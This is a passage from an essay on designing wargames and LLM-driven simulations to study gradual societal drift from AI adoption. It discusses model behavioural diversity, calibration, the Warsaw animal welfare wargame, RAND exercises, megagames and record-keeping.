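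These instructions are a very clear example of decision-centred framing. The story is built from the leaders' plans, and everyone else's behaviour appears as a surprise. To include a gradual change, the control would have to present it as an unexpected consequence every month, and might well forget it in the next turn or replace it with something more exciting.

Automation makes simulations easy to repeat. Hogan and Brennen simulated a dispute between two invented countries 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. The personas clearly affected the outcome, which isn't very surprising, since the hawks had instructions to pursue their goals even if it meant starting a war.

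Twenty runs leave a wide 95% confidence interval for two hawks, from about 48% to 85%. With 2,000 runs it would narrow to about two percentage points on either side, but that would only show more precisely how often that language model writes a story with a war in it, not how often real hawks fight. Hogan and Brennen themselves advise against taking the raw probabilities too seriously.

Running a simulation many times is more useful for finding rare events and comparing versions. If three runs in 2,000 end with both countries losing control of their own militias, an analyst can read those three and ask whether the mechanism is plausible. This partly serves Schelling's purpose of finding things that nobody would have put on a list. People can benefit in the same way during play. In April 2025, six people played a Snow Globe game with AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan,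 Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered.

### Simulated leaders and simulated populations

A game with two simulated presidents still focuses on those two presidents, even if it is run 10,000 times. To study drift, the designer has to simulate actors such as firms, customers and voters, whose behaviour normally appears in the game as unexpected consequences.

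Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Shall We Play a Game?*, review 100 works on AI in wargames and usefully distinguish how much freedom the players have from how much the adjudicator has. In chess, neither has any. In Snow Globe, both can say almost anything, and research has been moving quickly in that direction. Only the players have freedom in the board game Diplomacy, where they negotiate in ordinary language and fixed rules decide the results.

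That last combination seems the most promising for drift. A language model could act for each of 1,000 insurers, read about that insurer's finances and competitors, and decide in its own words how many clerks to keep. Ordinary code would then add up the clerks, costs and mistakes. The facilitator's preference for dramatic events wouldn't affect the totals, and a loss of two per cent of clerks each year would still show in them after twenty years.

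Simulating a population requires many more decisions than simulating a few leaders. If 1,000 insurers each make one decision in each of 20 turns, a single run requires 20,000 decisions. Populations are also easy to simulate badly. In a Snow Globe version of a tabletop exercise about AI incidents, one language model stands in for the combined wisdom of the human group. That may be fine for testing an exercise before people play it, but a single player representing the public would be unrealistically coordinated, as would a single player representing all employers.

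### Whether language models behave like people

A thousand simulated insurers are useful only if they differ from each other roughly as real insurers do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players of the AI race experiment and found that the models mostly didn't vary in the way people did. It used 60 sequences of choices from each model and 340 from people.

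| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| The three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matches people closely on average, but less closely in its sequences of play. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two patterns, both of which began with the two sides playing safely.

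Human choices and those of Claude Sonnet 5 depended most on what the rival had just done, while GPT-5-nano responded most to who was ahead, and two of the Gemini models responded most to the stated level of risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally took more risks when it was last than when it was leading (33% against 20%), but describing the company's executive as a risk-taker reversed this (50% when last against 63% when leading).

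This lack of variety is a serious problem for simulating drift, because cascades depend on differences between agents. Macy and Evtushenko point out that if all 100 firms have a threshold of 1, none of them adopts, even though every firm is keen and needs only one example. A hundred copies of the same language model could easily get stuck in the same way, or all adopt in the first turn, and neither result would be much evidence about real firms. Mixing several models and personas would add variety, but it might not match the variety among real firms.

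Some models may not be following the game at all. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could update the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models probably do much better, but the designer has to check, because a plausible move doesn't prove that the model is tracking who is winning.

In another test, the words "safe" and "unsafe" were replaced with the letters P and Q. The same Qwen model's choices then changed with the story around the game if P meant safe, but not if Q did. The researchers treat this result cautiously because the model had failed their comprehension test. Brennan and colleagues noticed a different bias while testing Snow Globe. Another small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else. A designer might mistake the peaceful endings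 this bias produces for evidence about the real world.

### Calibration and assumptions

Calibration means setting a model's numbers so that it reproduces something already known. It's harder for drift than for most subjects, and the threshold model shows why. Suppose that the share of firms using AI rose from 35% last year to 40% this year. We can infer something about the thresholds of the firms that have adopted, but we know only that the other 60% have thresholds above 35%, since they didn't adopt in response to last year's level. Whether adoption stops at 41% or continues to 100% depends on the thresholds of those remaining firms, so two models could fit the past equally well and predict completely different futures.

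Surveys could ask managers what would persuade them to adopt AI, though people are often bad at predicting this. Researchers could also run experiments like the AI race with managers as players. They could study past technologies, whose histories are complete, but they would have to argue that firms will treat AI as they treated computers or electricity.

No single set of parameter values will be certain, so a modeller should report results across many. The most useful finding would be one that holds under stricter and looser rules, different networks of who copies whom, and pauses in AI progress. If an outcome appears only when m is above a certain value, the modeller should report that value with the outcome. Simulations that use language models should also be rerun with a different underlying model, which is as basic a test as changing a number in an equation.

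### Making the results memorable

Even a well-tested simulation is less memorable to officials than a game. A former official can remember for years that she ordered a shutdown in a game and it failed, while few people would remember a chart with 2,000 grey lines. Perla and McGrady argue that players feel responsible for a game's events, which helps to explain the difference. Officials could therefore ignore the simulation even when it is the better evidence.

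One solution, from companion modelling, is to let officials play a part in the simulation before they see its results. An official could run one ordinary insurer among 999 simulated ones, with a budget to meet and a board that wants to know why competitors are cheaper. She would probably cut her checks on AI decisions a little each year. The computer could then replay the industry's history with her insurer keeping all its checks, to show her how much difference her caution would have made and what it would have cost her.

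Researchers can also pick one run and tell it as a story, but this could easily bring decision-centred framing back. The best story will usually come from a run with a scandal, a brave regulator or a narrow escape, and readers will assume it is typical. To avoid this, researchers could commit beforehand to telling the story of the run with the median outcome, from the point of view of a randomly chosen insurer.

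## Games with many players and less powerful roles

An organiser could ask people to play some of the 999 insurers instead of simulating them all. This would add both players and a new kind of role, and these two changes have different effects.

If sixty people play Intelligence Rising in its usual four teams, each team has fifteen members. They will argue more, and a president's colleagues may talk him out of something rash, but the game still has four teams and eight policy actions per turn. A designer could instead keep the game at twelve players and give three of them the roles of a trade unionist, a journalist and a farmer. These three may raise points nobody else would have thought of, but each still speaks for a whole group.

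*It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post, quotes an account of five American political exercises that involved 175 people, or about 35 in each. The exercises explored how authoritarian parts of Donald Trump's agenda might fare against lawful efforts to check abuses of power. The roles included cabinet secretaries, military commanders, members of Congress, judges, state governments and the news media. This cast suited the question because any of these institutions could obstruct a president at a particular moment. It would be less suitable for studying how a population slowly gets used to something.

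### What players need before small changes add up

*Rehearsing the Future*, another forum post, says that players' decisions in a tabletop exercise have consequences and "together they generate emergent effects". This is only true if something in the game combines the decisions, and a facilitator's short description of the world will probably leave out most of the small ones.

Players need goals of their own for the game to produce drift. Someone playing a hospital manager should be trying to balance the hospital's budget. If she is told to secure a good future for humanity, she will make decisions as a president would, but with less money. People who volunteer for AI exercises are often already worried about AI, so the game has to give them a reason to act as a busy manager would. For example, the manager could lose her job if costs stay above those of the hospital across town.

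Players in these roles should also see only part of what is going on. A hospital manager might know her own accounts and hear rumours about two competitors. If she could see that half of the country's hospitals can no longer work without AI, she might call the other managers together and agree to stop relying on it, which real managers would find much harder.

Finally, the effects of their actions have to last. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2025) achieve this with a simple rule in a futures game that isn't about AI. Players spend three eras building societies out of cards called building blocks, and each block they place stays in play and keeps producing resources. A block that produces one unit per era gives a player three units by the end if they build it in the first era, but only one if they wait until the last. Nobody has to remember the block or judge its importance. Each player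 also tells the story of their society so far, but only after a disruptive event, which may well dominate the story.

Without a rule like this, small effects tend to disappear. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of a product's remaining buyers to give it up each round. It will have persuaded about 8% of the original buyers after four rounds and about 33% after twenty. But a facilitator who judges each round separately could reasonably announce every time that the campaign had no noticeable effect, which would leave the total at zero after twenty rounds.

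### The animal welfare wargame in Warsaw

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal advocacy movement met in Warsaw for a wargame about AGI and animal welfare. The organiser, Sentient Futures, wanted to know whether the movement's strategies would still work if AI advanced rapidly. It assigned the players roles in governments, AI companies, animal agriculture, alternative-protein companies, advocacy groups, funders and the media. They negotiated over four rounds in three hours.

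The game's scenario began in January 2029, when China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for managing caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat by executive order. After the second round, the organisers announced that American laboratories had developed AGI.

The advocates tried several things, mostly without much success:

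- They ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa, but these had little effect on consumers, who cared about price and availability.
- They organised a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in animal agriculture. This worked briefly, but the employees became replaceable once AGI arrived, and the government ordered the company to fire them.
- They began to agree with farming companies on measures of animal welfare that the new systems could monitor. The work lost momentum because no law or retailer required it, and the advocates went back to opposing the industry.

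Meanwhile, the United States and China moved towards war. Governments put food security ahead of animal welfare. Some American animal groups lost their tax-exempt status after lobbying by the farming industry. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president.

Sentient Futures' runs of its game are weak evidence that minor actors hardly matter when great powers are competing over AI. Sentient Futures reports that every run ended with the United States and China escalating, and one player found it striking that the animal scenario had ended this way twice. But the runs weren't independent tests, because Sentient Futures had adapted the game from the AI 2027 exercise, which is about a race between those two countries, after running that exercise once unchanged. The runs may well have ended the same way because of what the two versions have in common.

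The organisers also don't explain how anyone decided what the players' actions achieved. Nobody seems to have played the African consumers, so whoever judged the campaigns had to guess how much people would care about caged chickens when the meat was cheap. The guess is plausible, but it isn't evidence about real consumers. The effects of an executive order are much easier to judge, because people know roughly what happens when a president bans a product.

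Players also complained that the advocates' normal campaigning had no time to work, which might be a realistic consequence of fast AI progress or might result from the game having four rounds. They admitted to being "woefully underprepared" and thought nobody playing the animal groups had worked out a strategy beforehand. Sentient Futures says it might force more of the actions to be about animals next time, which suggests that the AI race took up much of the players' attention.

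Even in this game, the less powerful roles had some influence, through modest early actions that became valuable later. Funders built relationships with sympathetic employees of AI companies, and as a result those employees gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars when they became extremely rich. An early coalition between welfare and rights groups became essential when funders stopped supporting the rights groups.

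The ban on cultivated meat also had a lasting effect, and may have been a pivotal decision, because the American industry stopped developing while AI was helping alternative-protein companies elsewhere improve their products. Governments in the game easily reversed older welfare rules, but the damage from the ban would have been hard to undo.

A shift from pork to chicken could have been a good example of distributed drift in the Warsaw game. A chicken provides much less meat than a pig, so farmers raise and kill far more animals when people switch. Millions of shoppers could cause this by buying whatever is cheaper, without wanting more animals to suffer. In the game, though, the shift came up as a Chinese government proposal, which met resistance from a culture attached to pork. The players could discuss whether to encourage that resistance, but the game doesn't seem to have included the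 shoppers whose purchases would have determined the outcome.

### RAND's business and civil society leaders

RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario changes the roles without adding players. According to the summary of RAND's April 2026 report on it, players act as business and civil society leaders dealing with problems that AI has caused. Like the officials in RAND's other exercises, they face a crisis under the Day After method and must devise both immediate and longer-term responses.

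This does change the perspective, but the players still represent leaders. Someone playing the head of a union can negotiate over redundancies or call a strike, but isn't playing the employee who stops practising a skill because the software is faster, or the supervisor who stops checking.

It's hard to tell what the new roles added to the conclusions, because RAND combines the results with those of other scenarios. Its report on economic disruption covers both this scenario and one called Economic Crisis. RAND found that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They also worried that income tax revenue would shrink just as demands for public spending grew, and that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist governments.

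The Societal Warfare exercises treat job losses differently. Players act as government policymakers while China exploits Americans' anger about AI and unemployment, then attacks AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond, and RAND recommends faster attribution and more ways to retaliate. Players also noticed that the propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because it was convincing. That distrust presumably developed over years before the scenario began.

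The difference might come from the roles or equally from the scenarios, since one scenario has a foreign enemy and the other doesn't need one. RAND could test this by giving the Societal Warfare scenario to players who represent employers, unions and local newspapers. If they also spent most of the session on attribution, the scenario would seem to matter more than the roles.

The new roles also didn't change who was supposed to act. RAND addresses the recommendations in its economic report to policymakers. One of them nevertheless suits slow change well. Legislators would authorise emergency fiscal measures in advance, to take effect when job displacement passes a threshold, so nobody would have to declare a crisis first. In its report on loss of control, which also includes Business and Civil Society games, RAND hopes to help readers understand "the decisions likely to matter most once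 such an event begins". The framing is still decision-centred, although the decision-makers now include company directors as well as ministers.

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, come closer to the level at which drift happens. They argue that governments alone probably can't manage the risks in time, partly because AI's effects appear largely outside direct state control. They suggest that even a small company could make a named executive responsible for AI, list its uses of AI, sort them by risk, and make sure a person can override the important ones. Large buyers, investors and insurers could help spread these standards by rewarding careful companies.

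An insurer that refused to cover companies without a human override might change thousands of companies' habits at once. That would be a good reason to include an insurer in a game. But Cibralic and colleagues draw on interviews and existing literature as well as five RAND exercises, so these ideas may not have come from the games.

Inviting people from industry also predates the AI exercises. In 1995, Molander and colleagues included representatives of telecommunications and information-systems companies in RAND's exercises on cyberattacks, alongside senior national security officials. The exercises were meant to help develop a national strategy, so the industry participants could make a government's plans more realistic without shifting the focus to how their own companies slowly changed.

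### Megagames and large online games

A megagame brings together dozens of players, sometimes hundreds, with several facilitators who each run part of it. In Watch the Skies, a well-known example by the British designer Jim Wallman, national governments respond to the arrival of aliens while journalists report on them. Members of the same government go to different tables to deal with diplomacy, military matters and science. This gives players partial information without a special rule. For example, a foreign minister can make a promise that the chief scientist doesn't hear about until later.

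Megagames could be useful for studying how an organisation loses track of what it has agreed to. But they often give most of the power to governments, and their many simultaneous meetings produce plenty of dramatic incidents. The Endgame, Phoenix's large AI game, has enough players for a different approach. Whether such a game can show drift depends on whether its players make routine decisions that last, or just have more people to negotiate with.

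World Without Oil, an online game from 2007, is a better precedent for recording adaptation spread across many people. It ran for 32 days, with each day representing a week of a worsening oil shortage. The organisers published news and fuel prices, and players described how they would cope in blog posts, videos and phone messages. About 1,900 people signed up, and they sent in roughly 1,500 contributions. Players mostly played themselves, so they knew their jobs, families and commutes far better than an official playing a president knows that role.

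The players described small changes, such as sharing cars or growing vegetables, that a cabinet exercise would probably never mention. However, the organisers controlled the course of the shortage, so the price of fuel wouldn't automatically have fallen the next day even if all the players had given up driving. The game could therefore record how people adapt to a change, but not how their adaptations cause the next one. The players had also volunteered and were writing for an audience, and planting a garden made a better story than grumbling and paying more for petrol.

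Other large online games mostly collected proposals. In *Catalysts for Change*, which the Institute for the Future ran with the Rockefeller Foundation over three days in April 2012, people around the world suggested new ways to address poverty. At the same time, about 75 activists and other invited guests held a discussion in California, and the online players could send them questions. For its 2008 game *Superstruct*, the institute asked several thousand players to imagine themselves in 2019 and invent new kinds of organisations to deal with global threats. In the US Navy's MMOWGLI, which began with a game about Somali piracy in 2011, players posted short ideas on virtual cards, others extended or challenged them, and some ideas became action plans.

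These formats are good at finding ideas that a small group of experts would miss, which was what Schelling valued in games. But drift consists largely of things people do without thinking they matter, such as no longer checking the software's work because they're busy. Players are unlikely to post cards proposing such things, because they propose what they think people should do.

An online exercise can also involve a large, varied group without giving anyone a role. ClimateWorks (2020) used an online platform to develop scenarios of how the world might change by 2050 and what this could mean for cutting emissions. More than 150 people from universities, businesses, governments and civil society in 38 countries contributed. Such a group can describe gradual changes in many places, but its members don't have to decide whether to give up the habits they describe.

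An AI version of World Without Oil could recruit accountants, teachers and hospital administrators to play themselves for 30 days, with each day representing six months, for a total of fifteen years. Every morning, they would receive a short message about their own workplace. A new tool might be a little cheaper, or the last colleague who understood the old system might be about to retire. Players would report how they responded, and a computer would use the totals to write the next day's conditions. If many of them stopped training junior staff, experienced staff would become harder to hire, so players would be adapting at least partly to conditions they had caused.

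### What extra players cost

The most obvious drawback of having many players is the work it creates for facilitators. If 30 players each attempt two open-ended actions per round, someone has to judge 60 actions. At one minute each, this takes an hour, which is longer than a whole round in most AI exercises. Several facilitators can divide the work, but they may judge similar actions differently. It's much quicker to let players choose routine actions from a short menu with fixed effects, so that facilitators only have to judge unusual ones.

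The records also get worse quickly as players are added, because the number of possible private conversations grows faster than the number of players. With *n* players, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so eight players have 28, the 19 players in Warsaw had 171, and forty players have 780. No notetaker can follow every conversation. Two players may remember the same agreement differently, and if both versions end up in the report, readers won't know which one influenced what happened next.

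Players with little power may also try to gain it through dramatic actions. In Warsaw, a donor tried to kill the president after progress had stalled and some organisations had lost their tax status. Desperate people do sometimes become violent, so such an attack could happen in reality. But a player doesn't risk prison, and an assassination attempt attracts more attention than another leaflet. Sentient Futures notes that rogue actions had large but unpredictable effects. A facilitator could allow them but require the player to explain who would help, what it would cost and why nobody would notice, then roll dice for the result.

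Invented powers can be harder to notice. Several Warsaw teams tried to use narrow AI tools for unrelated jobs, such as choosing a campaign's targets with a system for modelling alternative proteins. Sentient Futures describes this as confusion between narrow AI and AGI. Giving each player a page describing what their organisation owns and what it can't do would help, but if the page is too strict, it will also prevent the surprising but reasonable ideas that make human players worth inviting.

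Ordinary roles can also be dull, since deciding how many claims clerks to keep is less fun than playing a president. But the Beer Distribution Game consists entirely of routine orders, which suggests that such decisions can hold players' attention if the score is clear. For more than a few dozen organisations, it is probably cheaper to simulate most of them and have people play a small sample.

### What to record each round

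RAND's notes cover the discussions, decisions and "moments of hesitation" in each session, according to Girven. This is useful for understanding how officials think in a crisis. Slow change requires a record of what people did without hesitating as well, because nobody discusses a choice that seems obvious. Players therefore have to report it themselves, on a form that takes a minute or two:

- how much of the organisation's work AI now does
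- how many people there could still do that work without AI
- what the player changed this round, and why
- what the player left alone because it seemed to be working
- what the player thinks similar organisations are doing.

Facilitators should write down the size of every effect they decide on, even if it is only 2%, and carry it into the next round. They should also mark which events they had planned before play started.

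Suppose that 24 players run ordinary organisations while a few others play the government and AI companies. Each organisation starts with ten people who can work without AI. The players try to keep their costs down and can see only two of their competitors. An invented game might go like this:

| Round | People who can work without AI | Change since last round | Largest cut by one organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
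| Start | 240 | | |
| 1 | 225 | −15 | 2 |
| 2 | 203 | −22 | 2 |
| 3 | 180 | −23 | 2 |
| 4 | 158 | −22 | 2 |
| 5 | 139 | −19 | 2 |
| 6 | 124 | −15 | 2 |

By the end, almost half of the trained people are gone, although no organisation ever cut more than two in a round, which is less than 1% of the original total. In the sixth round, the president orders everyone to switch off AI for a week, and 11 of the 24 organisations can't operate. Players relying on memory would probably spend the debrief arguing about the president's order. With the table, they could also ask why the same order might have worked in the second round, and what each of them was thinking when they made their cuts.

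The organisers must decide who sees these totals during play. If everyone sees them, the players may start to coordinate because of a chart that their real counterparts wouldn't have. But the government has no chance to act early if the totals are hidden from everyone. One compromise is to make the government use one of its few actions on a survey. The figures would arrive a round late, and the president would have to give up something more urgent to get them.
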